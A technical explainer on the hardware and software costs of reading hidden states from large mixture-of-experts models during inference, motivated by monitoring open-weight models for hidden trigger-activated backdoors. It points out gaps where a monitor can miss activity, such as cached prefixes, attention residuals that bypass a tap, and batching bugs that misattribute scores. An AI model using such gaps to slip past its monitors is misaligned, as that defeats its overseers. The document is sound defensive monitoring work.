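# The cost of reading internal activations from large mixture-of-experts models during inference

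## Mixture-of-experts models and how they are served

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a language model whose feed-forward layers consist of many expert networks, and each token (a word or word fragment) uses only a few of them. Developers like the design because it lets them add parameters without a matching rise in computation per token. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (Huang, Lou and Xiao, 2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro, Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS as MoE models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, called its active parameters, to process each token.

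Several of the largest MoE models have open weights, so an organisation can download them, run them on its own GPUs, and access every value they compute. It usually has no access to the training process, so it may worry that the model contains behaviour that appears only when some trigger, perhaps a phrase or a kind of document, occurs in the input. Testers who do not know the trigger are unlikely to find it. One possible defence is to score the model's internal states on every request and flag requests whose states look unlike those of ordinary traffic. To do this, a team has to decide which internal values to read and needs to know how much overhead reading them will add on a server with users waiting.

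### One token through an MoE layer

A transformer, the network behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. At each point in the stack, each token has a hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers whose length is the model's width. Each block adds its output to the hidden state, and this running sum, which passes from the bottom of the stack to the top, is called the residual stream. Attention moves information between tokens, whereas the feed-forward block works on each token separately, so a trigger phrase early in a prompt can affect later tokens only through attention.

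In an MoE model most or all of the feed-forward blocks are MoE layers. Take DeepSeek-V3, whose width is 7,168, and let $x$ be one token's residual stream after attention. The layer first normalises it, rescaling the vector to a standard magnitude, to give $u$. The router, a small network with one learned vector $e_i$ for each expert, then computes a score for every expert $i$:

$$s_i = \sigma(u \cdot e_i)$$

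where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Next the router selects the set $S$ of $k$ experts with the highest values of $s_i + b_i$. The correction $b_i$ exists to spread the load: training raises it for neglected experts and lowers it for overworked ones. It affects only the selection. The weights on the chosen experts come from the original scores, rescaled to add up to one:

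$$g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in S} s_j}$$

Each selected expert is a small feed-forward network $E_i$ that maps $u$ to 2,048 intermediate values and back to a vector of 7,168. There is also a shared expert, $E_{\text{sh}}$, which processes every token whatever the router selects. The layer's output is

$$y = x + E_{\text{sh}}(u) + \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(u)$$

and $y$ is the residual stream that the next layer receives. The equations in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) have this form but leave out the normalisation step, and some implementations also multiply the routed sum by a constant.

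A tap is a point at which someone reads the model's state. It could go almost anywhere along this path, and the amount of data depends on where it is. The residual stream before or after the layer is 7,168 numbers. The router's scores are 256 numbers, one per expert, and the list of selected experts is eight integers. That list, collected over all the MoE layers, is the routing record. The intermediate values inside the eight selected experts total 16,384 numbers (8 × 2,048), more than twice the residual stream, and on a large server they are stored on whichever GPUs hold those experts.

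### Prefill, decode and the batch

A server handles each request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each step takes the previous token as its input. Both phases use the same layers and weights, but a different part of the hardware usually limits the speed of each.

A GPU has to fetch weights from its memory before it can multiply by them. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) analyses this with a ratio called arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations per byte fetched. A GPU's ridge point is its peak arithmetic rate divided by its peak memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of computations whose intensity is below the ridge point, while the arithmetic rate limits those above it. Nvidia's H200 can fetch 4.8 trillion bytes per second and perform 989.5 trillion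 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so its ridge point is about 206 operations per byte.

A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, and applying it to one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. So if $n$ tokens share one fetch of the weights, the intensity is roughly $n$. A prompt of 2,000 tokens raises a dense layer's intensity far above 206, so arithmetic usually limits prefill. In decode, a single request processes one token per step, so the intensity is about 1 and the GPU spends nearly all its time fetching weights.

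Servers reduce this waste by batching. Under continuous batching, the server merges tokens from many users' requests into one forward pass, and new requests can join at each step without waiting for earlier ones to finish. The matrix of hidden states at a tap therefore holds rows from different users, some from prompts and some from answers. The extraction code has to track which request each row belongs to.

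MoE models need larger batches because the router divides the tokens among many experts. In DeepSeek-V3 each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, so an average expert receives 1/32 of the batch. To give every expert 206 tokens, the server would need about 6,600 tokens in each step. For Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that selects 8 of 384 experts, the same calculation gives about 9,900. In DeepSeek's own deployment, memory access limits the experts during decode. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* nonetheless argues that decode is becoming less memory-bound, since newer attention designs leave room for batches large enough to bring it close to the ridge point. When memory access limits decode, the GPU has spare arithmetic capacity, so a small monitoring calculation on a hidden state should add almost no time, provided that it adds little memory traffic. A server with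 very large batches has less spare capacity for monitoring.

Attention also needs data about every earlier token. Recomputing that data at each step would be far too slow, so the server keeps it in GPU memory, in the KV cache (named for "keys" and "values", the two vectors that attention stores per token). The cache grows with the text. For GPT-3, an older dense model, one request of 2,048 tokens needs about 9 GB. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, needs 1/67 as much per token. Any buffer that holds extracted hidden states on the GPU leaves less room for the KV cache, so fewer requests fit in the batch.

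When many requests begin with the same system prompt, a server can keep the KV cache for that prompt and skip recomputing it. DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a version that stores these caches on disk. No forward pass runs for the skipped tokens, so they have no hidden states to read. To cover those tokens, a monitor must either reuse the scores it saved when they were first processed or have the server process them again.

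CUDA graphs also make activations harder to read. Each decode step consists of many short GPU operations, and the CPU may not issue them fast enough. A CUDA graph records the whole sequence so that the GPU can replay it without separate instructions for each operation. Python code inserted between two layers does not run during the replay, so the operator must either include the operations that read activations in the recording or turn the graphs off and accept slower decoding. Ordinary changes to a server can also require turning them off. Yuan and Zhao (2026), in *Searching for Plans You Can Actually Build*, had to disable CUDA graphs because of a recording conflict on two generations of Nvidia hardware, although they were only tuning a server for speed and were not reading hidden states.

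### Splitting a model across GPUs

At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2's weights take up 1.04 TB. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so eight of them can hold the weights with less than 90 GB left over for the KV cache and everything else. Operators of models this large combine several ways of dividing the work:

- Tensor parallelism splits the weights of each layer across GPUs, which compute partial results and combine them.
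- Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a consecutive run of layers, and hidden states pass from one GPU to the next.
- Data parallelism makes copies of the weights, and each copy works on its own requests.

DeepSeek serves V3 in units of 32 GPUs for prefill and 320 GPUs for decode, combining tensor, data and expert parallelism. Huang and colleagues report that in the decode units, each of the 256 routed experts has its own GPU and the remaining GPUs hold extra copies of the busiest experts. The busiest experts change with the traffic, so DeepSeek's system recalculates the placement periodically, for example every ten minutes. Yuan and Zhao note that the same model used 64-way expert parallelism in training and up to 320-way in decode, so no single layout suits every job.

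Code that reads activations correctly on one GPU may therefore retrieve only part of a hidden state on another server, or the expert it needs may be on a different machine. Tools such as vLLM-Lens have to handle both cases. Reading activations inside an expert is more fragile than reading the hidden state, because the serving system may have moved the expert since the last read.

### Width and parameter count

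The dimensions below come from the developers' own documents. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and *DeepSeek-V4* cover DeepSeek's models, while the Kimi Team's report *Kimi K2* (2025) and Kimi's model card for Kimi K3 cover Moonshot's. K3 came out in July 2026, and its developer (Kimi, 2026) describes it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Layers | Width | Routed experts | Experts per token |
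|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 61 | 7,168 | 256 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04T | 32.6B | 61 | 7,168 | 384 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B | 13B | 43 | 4,096 | 256 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 61 | 7,168 | 384 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B | 93 | 7,168 | 896 | 16 |

The expert counts exclude shared experts. Kimi K3 has two shared experts, and the other models have one each. Dense layers have no router. DeepSeek-V3 has three dense layers and Kimi K2 has one, so their routing records cover 58 and 60 layers, respectively.

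Four of these models have the same width, although the largest of the four has more than four times as many parameters as the smallest. Adding experts to a layer does not widen the residual stream. Dense models have no experts to add, so their developers have tended to make them wider and deeper. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Kimi K2 has over twice as many parameters, but its hidden states are less than half the size, at about 14 KB each in 16-bit precision. Reading the hidden state after every layer yields about 437,000 numbers per token in Kimi K2 and about 2.06 million in Llama 3.1 405B.

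Kimi K2 produces fewer hidden-state numbers than Llama per token, but more per unit of computation. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on each token, while Kimi K2 uses 32.6 billion of its trillion, about a twelfth as many as Llama, so it can process many more tokens with the same amount of computation. Per active parameter, Kimi K2 produces about 2.6 times as many hidden-state numbers as Llama. This estimate is based on the models' published dimensions, and real servers will depart from it, but it suggests that a busy MoE server could produce hidden states faster than a dense one with the same hardware.

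The newest designs also loosen the link between width and the size of the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4 replaces the simple addition at each block with what its developers call manifold-constrained hyper-connections. The residual stream becomes a matrix $X$ with four rows, each as long as the model is wide, and block $F$ updates it as

$$X_{\text{next}} = BX + C\,F(AX)$$

where $A$ mixes the four rows into one input for the block, $C$ distributes the block's output over the rows, and $B$ mixes the existing rows with each other. In V4-Pro the full stream is 4 × 7,168, or 28,672 numbers, wider than Llama's. The block's input $AX$ is still 7,168. A team could read that instead and save three quarters of the data, at the price of whatever the mixing discards.

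DeepSeek-V4 also differs in its routing. In its first three MoE layers, a fixed hash of the token's identity determines the experts, regardless of context. The routing record for those layers therefore adds no information to the prompt text, and a monitor can ignore it.

*GC-MoE K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's router works on the full 7,168 numbers, but a projection cuts them to 3,584 before they reach the routed experts, so a tap at the experts' input reads half as much. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) explains that K3 also has attention residuals, which let a layer read the residual streams of earlier layers directly. In a conventional model, whatever later layers receive from earlier ones about the current token has to pass through the residual stream in between, which makes a single well-placed tap attractive. In K3, some of this information can bypass the tap. How much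 this weakens a monitor in practice has to be measured.

### Hosting, extraction and scoring

A quoted cost for monitoring a model's internals may include up to three separate expenses. The largest is often hosting, which is the GPUs needed to run the model at all. Kimi K3's weights take at least 1.4 TB even at four bits per weight, which fills the entire memory of ten H200s before any request arrives. A company that already sells access to the model pays for hosting with or without a monitor, but for a research group that rents a cluster just to collect hidden states, hosting could be most of the bill.

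Extraction means copying hidden states out of the forward pass to a GPU buffer, the host machine's memory, disk or another machine. It uses memory and bandwidth, may interrupt the GPU's schedule, and requires engineers to maintain it as the serving software changes.

Scoring turns the extracted hidden states into a number that a monitor can act on. The scorer that needs the least computation is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each component of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. For Kimi K2, this takes 7,168 multiplications per token at one tap, against roughly 32.6 billion for the forward pass, or about one part in 4.5 million. But a probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour it is meant to catch, and a team worried about an unknown trigger has none. The team would have to use an anomaly score instead, which measures how far a hidden state lies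 from those of ordinary inputs. Some anomaly scores need little more computation than a probe, while others compare each new state with a large stored collection. All of them require the team to extract states from a lot of normal traffic beforehand.

The overhead of extraction depends largely on where scoring happens. If the probe runs on the same GPU as the tap, only one number per token has to leave that GPU, whereas a probe on another machine needs the whole hidden state sent to it. Published slowdowns also depend on the baseline server. A server running without CUDA graphs is already slower than it could be, so adding a tap may appear to slow it less than it would slow a fully tuned server.

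## Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking and the byte budget behind it

Sending whole hidden states off a GPU creates a steady stream of data, and a team can work out its size before writing any code:

$$\text{bytes per token} = \text{taps} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per value}$$

Kimi K2 has 7,168 activation values per token at each layer, and each value takes two bytes. Reading them after one layer therefore produces 14,336 bytes per token, and reading them after all 61 layers produces 874,496 bytes. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.kimi.kimi_provider*, a configuration page for its Megatron software, lists both the number of values and the number of layers.

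This formula uses the precision of the hidden states, which can differ from that of the weights. Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning model Moonshot AI derived from K2, stores its experts' weights in four bits. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, this quantization (the reduction to fewer bits) applies only to weights, so it does not shrink the hidden states. SGLang, an open-source inference server, keeps activations in 16 bits by default.

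Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code probably have the same budget, since *Kimi K2.7 Code*, a setup guide for the open-source server vLLM, lists one architecture for all three. Reading all 93 layers of Kimi K3 would produce 1.33 MB per token.

### Three billion tokens overnight

In February 2026, Michael Anderson, Michael Byun and Tucker Fross of Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the internals of AI models, published *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. The post describes a large extraction job that used a modified version of SGLang to read the residual stream of Kimi K2 Thinking at one layer. Goodfire wanted the data to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a small number of directions, which often correspond to concepts people recognise. The company estimates that tens of millions of tokens are enough for smaller models but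 a model this size needs billions.

The harvest covered 3 billion tokens, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia, and the compressed activations took up about 33 TB on disk. Each eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens per second with harvesting turned on, so ten nodes processed 140,000 per second and needed just under six hours.

Three billion tokens at 14,336 bytes each come to 43 TB uncompressed, so compression removed about 23% and left roughly 12.3 bits per value. Goodfire does not name the number format, but 8-bit values would have filled only 21.5 TB even without compression. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, would fit these figures well. It uses eight of its bits for a number's magnitude, and those bits compress easily because hidden-state values tend to have similar magnitudes.

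At 14,000 tokens per second, the raw data rate is about 200 MB per second on each node and 2 GB per second across all ten. Compression reduces the amount each node writes to about 154 MB per second. These rates are low for a server of this class.

Goodfire writes that the job would take over a year at 100 tokens per second, though the exact figure is 347 days. It says a "more naive approach" on the same hardware would take closer to a week, which implies about 500 tokens per second on each node. The finished system is about 28 times faster than that, but Goodfire does not describe the slower method. Some of the gain may therefore come from using an inference server at all, rather than from the way the system copies hidden states.

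The run used about 480 GPU-hours. *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists eight GPUs as the smallest deployment on Nvidia's H200, so a team almost has to rent whole nodes. LMSYS's blog post *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) assumes an H200 costs $2.30 per hour. If Goodfire paid a similar rate, the GPUs for the harvest cost about $1,100. This covers both hosting and extraction, but not storage, failed runs or the engineers' time.

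An anomaly score would probably require a much smaller harvest of ordinary traffic. A score built on the mean and covariance of the hidden states needs at least as many tokens as the hidden-state vector has components (7,168 here), and in practice many times more. At Goodfire's speed, one node would take about 12 minutes to collect activations for ten million tokens, which would fill 143 GB before compression.

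### From the GPU to the disk

The simplest way to harvest would be to copy each hidden state to the host machine as soon as the layer produces it, and to hold up the forward pass until the copy finishes. Goodfire names this kind of blocking transfer as the quickest way to ruin throughput. Its own system spreads the work over four steps, and only the first two happen during the forward pass:

1. The GPU copies the layer's hidden states into a staging buffer in its own memory. Goodfire allocates a pool of these buffers in advance, so the server does not have to request memory in the middle of a pass.
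2. The server adds a small record to a ring buffer, a fixed-size queue on the CPU side whose slots it reuses. The record holds a reference to the staged data, notes on which tokens it covers, and a CUDA event, a marker that shows when the GPU has finished the copy.
3. A separate CPU thread, which Goodfire calls a sidecar, waits for the event and then copies the data into pinned host memory. The operating system cannot move pinned memory or swap it out to disk, so the GPU can transfer data there directly and at high speed.
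4. A writer thread takes the data from pinned memory, sorts it by document, compresses it and writes it to disk.

The extra copy in the first step lets the server reuse the original memory for the next layers while the slower transfer to the host is still pending. SGLang already handles its own results in a similar way. SGLang's *Pipeline Parallelism* explains that the server puts forward passes and transfers to the host on separate streams (queues of GPU operations), so the two can run at the same time.

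Goodfire read the residual stream just after the feed-forward block had added its output. By that point the eight GPUs had already combined their partial results, so Goodfire did not need to collect pieces of a vector from different GPUs.

### Which vector belongs to which token

The writer thread's sorting is difficult because continuous batching puts tokens from unrelated requests end to end in one long matrix. Chunked prefill also cuts long prompts into pieces and processes them in separate passes. SemiAnalysis' *Chunked prefill* explains that a long prompt would otherwise occupy the GPU until it was finished, and every user already receiving an answer would have to wait.

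Suppose a server processes at most 8,192 tokens per pass and receives document A with 10,000 tokens, B with 3,000 and C with 1,500. The first pass might contain the first 8,192 tokens of A. The second could contain the remaining 1,808 tokens of A, followed by all of B and C, which makes a matrix of 6,308 rows. The rows carry no labels. To find the position of row $r$ within its document $j$, the writer needs two further numbers:

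$$\text{position} = c_j + (r - o_j)$$

Here $o_j$ is the row where document $j$ starts in this batch, and $c_j$ is the number of its tokens processed in earlier passes. Counting from zero, row 500 of the second pass is token 8,692 of document A, because $c_A$ is 8,192 and $o_A$ is 0. Row 2,000 is token 192 of document B, which starts at row 1,808.

The server masks attention between documents, so tokens in one document cannot attend to tokens in another, even when they share a matrix. Batching therefore doesn't change the meaning of each hidden state, but it mixes up the order in which the states arrive. Goodfire's writer splits every batch at the document boundaries and labels each piece with a sequence identifier, a token offset and a chunk index, so that programs that use the data later can join the pieces of a long document.

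The information for this split comes from SGLang's internal records, where some fields, such as the one for sequence lengths, change meaning between prefill and decode. SGLang can also put prefill and decode tokens in the same batch if the operator enables this, so a monitor on a live server may have to handle both kinds of row in one pass. Other tools avoid part of the problem by restricting the server. For example, according to vLLM's *Extract Hidden States*, operators must turn off chunked prefill to use vLLM's built-in extraction.

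SGLang's own option for returning hidden states has already had errors in this bookkeeping. In *[Bug] Hidden states is not correctly acquired for batched processing*, GitHub user fuvty ran a small Qwen model on four prompts at once and expected one newly computed vector for each. The server instead returned something like one vector for the first prompt, three for the second and none for the other two. The same code worked correctly with a single prompt.

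The cause involved prefix caching, SGLang's reuse of the KV cache for repeated text. Dutch-voyage (2025), in *[FIX] fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect*, pointed out that SGLang moved through the batch by each prompt's full length, although the batch held only the uncached tokens. The proposed fix counted only the new tokens. Another user then found that a repeated request still returned just one vector for its prompt.

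That last result is expected, since SGLang reuses the longest stored prefix it can find, as LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) explains. An operator who wants every vector can turn the cache off. The indexing error is more serious for a monitor, because it could attach one user's anomaly score to another user's request without any visible failure. A team can test for it by sending known prompts alone and then in mixed batches, and checking that the vectors match to within rounding error.

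The code that Dutch-voyage quoted also shows that the built-in option differs greatly from Goodfire's pipeline. The built-in option copies the hidden states to the CPU as part of processing the batch's output and converts them into Python lists. Each number in a list takes about 32 bytes instead of two, so one token's vector grows from 14 KB to about 229 KB. This hardly matters for a few research prompts, but it would be poorly suited to scoring every request.

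### Which part of the hardware limits extraction

A queue can absorb short delays, but it will eventually fill if the disk is always slower than the model. A chunk of 8,192 tokens, the size in a sample log in SGLang's *Performance Tuning*, produces 117 MB of hidden states at one tap. A staging pool of 2 GB would hold 17 such chunks, or about ten seconds of output at Goodfire's speed. Once the pool is full, the server has to pause or discard data. Pausing is acceptable in an overnight research job, but on a live service it would make users wait. Discarding data there would leave some requests unmonitored. Goodfire does not state the size of its pool or what the server does when it fills.

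At 14,000 tokens per second, a chunk of 8,192 tokens takes 585 milliseconds, so every later step must handle the chunk's hidden states within that time to keep up. The table below estimates how long each step would take. Goodfire does not list its own hardware rates, so the GPU memory bandwidth is the H200 figure in Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, and the other rates are nominal or typical values for current server hardware.

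| Step | Assumed rate | One layer (117 MB) | All 61 layers (7.2 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy within GPU memory | 4.8 TB/s | 0.05 ms | 3 ms |
| PCIe link from one GPU to the host | 64 GB/s | 1.8 ms | 112 ms |
| 400-gigabit network port | 50 GB/s | 2.3 ms | 143 ms |
| Write to one SSD | 5 GB/s | 23 ms | 1,430 ms |

Writing one layer's activations takes even the single SSD only 4% of the available time. Saving all 61 layers raises the data rate to about 12 GB per second on each node. Writing to the SSD would then take more than twice as long as running the model, which makes disk writing the first limit.

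Three such drives could keep up, but they would soon be full. The whole job would produce 2.6 PB, or about 2 PB at Goodfire's compression ratio. Without compression, a node with 30 TB of local storage would run out of space after 41 minutes. If one CPU core can compress 500 MB per second, a node would need about 25 cores for compression alone.

A monitor that scores hidden states and then deletes them needs no disk, so the links between machines and the GPU's own memory matter more. The load on them grows with the server's speed. LMSYS reports that a cluster of 128 H200s running Kimi K2 processed 56,000 prefill tokens per second on each prefill node, four times Goodfire's rate. At that speed, one layer would produce about 800 MB per second per node, and all 61 layers would produce 49 GB per second. That would nearly fill a 400-gigabit port and take up three quarters of one GPU's PCIe link.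 A team could spread the load over all eight GPUs, since each has a full copy of the residual stream at the point where Goodfire reads it, but the total would still be 49 GB per second.

The KV cache is a useful comparison for the memory use. vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Usage Guide* includes a log from a server with eight H200s in which 46.8 GiB of GPU memory holds the cache for 715,072 tokens, or about 70 KB per token. A token's hidden state at one layer is a fifth of that size, and its hidden states from all 61 layers total more than 12 times that size. Staging one chunk from one layer would displace about 0.2% of the cache on the GPU that holds the buffer. Staging all 61 layers would displace about 14%, and adding a second buffer that fills while the first one empties would double that.

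The LMSYS cluster runs prefill and decode on different machines, so it already sends the KV cache for every prompt over the network. If the cache and the hidden states both use 16-bit values, sending one layer's hidden states to a separate scoring machine would add about 20% to this traffic. Sending every layer's hidden states would multiply the traffic by more than 13. A four-byte score per token, computed on the GPU, would add only 224 KB per second per node, even at 56,000 tokens per second.

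These estimates count bytes only. A transfer may also delay other work on the same link, and code that issues many small copies can be slow even when it moves few bytes in total. But reading a single layer uses so little of the available bandwidth that bandwidth is unlikely to be the main problem.

### How much harvesting slowed the server

Goodfire does not report how fast the same server runs with harvesting turned off, so the overhead cannot be calculated from its 14,000 tokens per second. DMI-Lib's developers did measure how much their extraction system slows a server under live requests. The best substitutes for Goodfire's missing baseline are results from other servers running the same or a closely related model.

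vLLM's guide gives 10,463 tokens per second for Kimi K2 Thinking on eight H200s without harvesting, and 13,290 after a change that divides the KV cache among the GPUs. Goodfire's figure is slightly higher than both. But vLLM's test included decode, which is much slower per token. Although about 95% of the tokens belonged to prompts, generating the other 5% may have taken a large share of the time. A prefill-only run on the same machine would probably have been faster.

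The LMSYS cluster's prefill nodes ran four times as fast as Goodfire's, which suggests the opposite conclusion. But LMSYS used the original Kimi K2 and spread the experts over many GPUs, while Goodfire split the model across eight. LMSYS also states that its methods had earlier given DeepSeek-R1 five times the throughput of plain tensor parallelism. A difference that large could explain the whole gap, even if harvesting caused no slowdown.

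Goodfire's server also seems to have had arithmetic capacity to spare. If its GPUs were H200s, multiplying by the active parameters at 14,000 tokens per second used about 12% of their peak 16-bit rate. Something else limited the speed, possibly communication between the GPUs, the handling of four-bit weights, the harvesting itself or delays in issuing instructions from the CPU.

CUDA graphs would have reduced that last kind of delay, but Goodfire left them out because it reasoned that they mainly help decode, and its job needed only prefill. SGLang's *Piecewise CUDA Graph* explains that they were once awkward for prefill because a recorded graph has a fixed size, while the number of prompt tokens changes from pass to pass.

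SGLang has since worked around this and now uses graphs for prefill by default. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) reports that, in tests with one request at a time, graphs made prefill 1.70 times as fast on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 1.60 times as fast on GLM-5.2, a much larger MoE model. The gain comes from removing pauses between GPU operations, so it should be smaller when each pass contains thousands of tokens and the GPU is busy with arithmetic, as was probably the case in Goodfire's run. A lightly loaded server could lose around 40% of its prefill speed if a team turned the graphs off to install a tap.

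It may not have to, because the new method, called breakable CUDA graphs, records the forward pass in segments and runs selected functions as ordinary Python between them. LMSYS designed the breaks for operations that a graph cannot record, but a function that copies hidden states could presumably run there too. SGLang added this method for prefill in April 2026, two months after Goodfire's post. The writer thread would also have to check for padding rows, which belong to no document, because servers that use graphs often pad a batch to the nearest recorded size.

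The figures are also Goodfire's own, from a post that doubles as a recruitment notice. The byte budget shows that the token count, storage and running time are consistent with one another, but not that the server ran at the stated speed.

The lack of decode measurements is a bigger gap for live monitoring. Goodfire used its sparse autoencoder to change the model's chain of thought during generation, with code built on the same modified server, so its software can reach the residual stream during decode. The company does not report how fast this runs.

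A prefill-only system can still cover the model's answers if the operator runs each finished conversation through the model again as a prompt. Goodfire prepared its data this way, generating text first and harvesting activations from it afterwards. Apart from rounding differences, the second pass produces the same hidden states as the original decode.

The GPU time added by a second pass depends on the length of the answers. In the LMSYS benchmark, each request had 2,000 prompt tokens and 100 output tokens, and a decode node generated 24,000 tokens per second. Processing the prompt and generating the answer takes about 40 milliseconds of node time, and a second pass over all 2,100 tokens adds 37.5 milliseconds, so monitoring would nearly double the GPU time per request. With 10,000 output tokens, the second pass would add about 47%, provided the decode rate stayed the same. The second pass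 would also start only once the answer was complete, so the operator would have to hold back the whole answer or accept that the monitor can flag a response but not stop it.

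## vLLM-Lens and models split across many GPUs

Goodfire split Kimi K2 Thinking across the eight GPUs of a single machine, but other deployments spread a model over several machines. vLLM-Lens, a free plugin for the vLLM server, can read activations in many of these layouts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released it in April 2026. The plugin's developers wanted to run probes on models that existing research tools could not load or ran too slowly.

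### How the plugin reads the residual stream

A client, meaning the program that sends requests to the server, asks for activations by adding a list of layers to an ordinary request. Alan Cooney's *vLLM-lens* (2026), the package's description page, explains what happens next:

1. The plugin reads the list before vLLM starts on the request. It attaches hooks, functions that run whenever a layer finishes, unless they are already in place.
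2. During each forward pass, the hooks use vLLM's records of where each request begins to select the right rows of the batch. They move those rows to host memory and compress them without loss.
3. When the answer is complete, the plugin collects the activations, trims any surplus and attaches them to the response. The surplus exists because vLLM's scheduler often runs a few tokens past the end of an answer.

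Requests with and without extraction can share a batch, so an operator could monitor only a sample of the traffic. But the activations arrive with the finished response, so scoring happens outside the server and too late to stop an answer midway. To send the activations over HTTP, the plugin encodes them as base64, a text format that adds a third to their size. The activations for a 2,000-token prompt, read at one layer of a model as wide as Kimi K2, would take up about 38 MB in this format before compression.

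An operator who scores every request would do better to run the probe inside the hook and send back only the score. Cooney notes that adding a new kind of hook requires editing the plugin's source code. The released version works only on the residual stream, so it cannot read the router's scores or the values inside an expert.

### Partial sums under tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism divides each weight matrix among the GPUs. Take the last matrix $W$ in a feed-forward block, which multiplies a vector of intermediate values $a$. With two GPUs, each holds half of the matrix's columns and the matching half of $a$:

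$$Wa = W_0 a_0 + W_1 a_1$$

GPU 0 computes the first term and GPU 1 the second. The GPUs then combine them with an all-reduce, a type of operation that AWS's *Tensor Parallelism (TP)* calls a collective. The all-reduce adds the partial results and gives every GPU the total.

Suppose the model has a width of two and one token's residual stream is (5, 1) before the block. GPU 0 computes (3, −2) and GPU 1 computes (−1, 4). After the all-reduce, both have the sum, (2, 2), and add it to the residual stream to get (7, 3). Because the GPUs hold identical copies, vLLM-Lens reads only the one on rank 0, the first GPU in the group. The plugin can also steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states. It has to add the vector on every GPU to keep the copies identical.

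A tap before the all-reduce would read (3, −2) on GPU 0. This is only a partial sum, but the software would report no error because the vector has the right number of entries. A linear probe with weights (1, −1) gives 5 on this partial sum and 0 on the block's true output. The operator could correct this by adding the scores from both GPUs, 5 and −5, but that works only for linear scores. The squared lengths of the two parts, 13 and 17, don't add up to the true output's squared length of 8. Many anomaly scores depend on squares of this kind, so the operator would have to add the vectors before scoring them, which repeats the work of the all-reduce.

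According to the software company Red Hat, tensor parallelism needs two all-reduces in each layer. In a standard transformer, one follows attention and the other follows the feed-forward block, and after either one, each GPU has the whole residual stream. Inside the blocks, each GPU has only its own attention heads or share of the intermediate values, so reading the full activations there requires concatenating the pieces from all the GPUs.

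Choi, Asif and colleagues (2023), in *FlexModel*, measured how much time this joining can take. Their library reassembles each split output before passing it to the user's code. They tested it on a simulated network of 32 linear layers, each 4,096 wide, on four A100 GPUs. A forward pass took 0.12 seconds without hooks and 0.40 seconds when the library gathered the output of every layer. Also copying the outputs to the host raised this to 6.07 seconds, or 2.63 seconds with pinned memory, so the copying took much longer than communication between the GPUs. These slowdowns are far larger than a single tap should produce, because the network was a toy with a hook on every layer.

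DMI-Lib avoids gathering during the forward pass. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how each GPU captures whatever it holds and labels it with its position in the layout, so that another program can join the pieces later. In tests on Qwen3-14B, a dense model, split across two and four GPUs, with 500 synthetic requests in offline batches, extraction slowed the server by 1.7% to 3.3% compared with the same software without it. If every GPU captures the residual stream, the system exports several identical copies, so an operator would want to restrict capture to one GPU per group, as vLLM-Lens does.

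### Pipeline, data, sequence and expert parallelism

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into stages, each run by one GPU or a group of GPUs, so a hidden state from layer 20 exists only on the stage that runs layer 20. If four stages share the 61 layers of Kimi K2, a monitor that compares layer 20 with layer 50 needs data from two stages, often on different machines. It can match the hidden states by request and token position. Large deployments often use tensor parallelism within each stage, in which case only the first GPU of each stage captures hidden states. With 16 GPUs arranged as four stages of four, at most four GPUs capture anything.

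Data-parallel attention puts different requests on different GPUs. It suits DeepSeek's models because their attention layers compress the KV cache into a form that all the attention heads share, so under tensor parallelism every GPU would store a duplicate of the cache. vLLM's *Expert Parallel Deployment* gives an example with DeepSeek-V3 on eight GPUs, where each GPU holds all the attention weights and an eighth of the experts. Each GPU also has the complete residual stream for its own requests and nothing for the others, so a tool has to capture activations on all eight. If it read only the first GPU, it would miss about seven eighths of the traffic. vLLM-Lens should capture all of it, since it reads the first GPU of each tensor-parallel group and here each group is a single GPU.

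Sequence parallelism splits the tokens of a batch among GPUs. One common form replaces the all-reduce with a reduce-scatter, which also adds the partial results but gives each GPU the totals for only some of the tokens. With two GPUs and a prompt of eight tokens, GPU 0 might hold complete vectors for the first four tokens and GPU 1 those for the last four. Capturing on rank 0 alone would then lose half the prompt, so both GPUs have to capture, and the reader has to put the tokens back in order. Cooney does not mention this layout, so a team that uses it should check that the number of captured rows equals the number of tokens.

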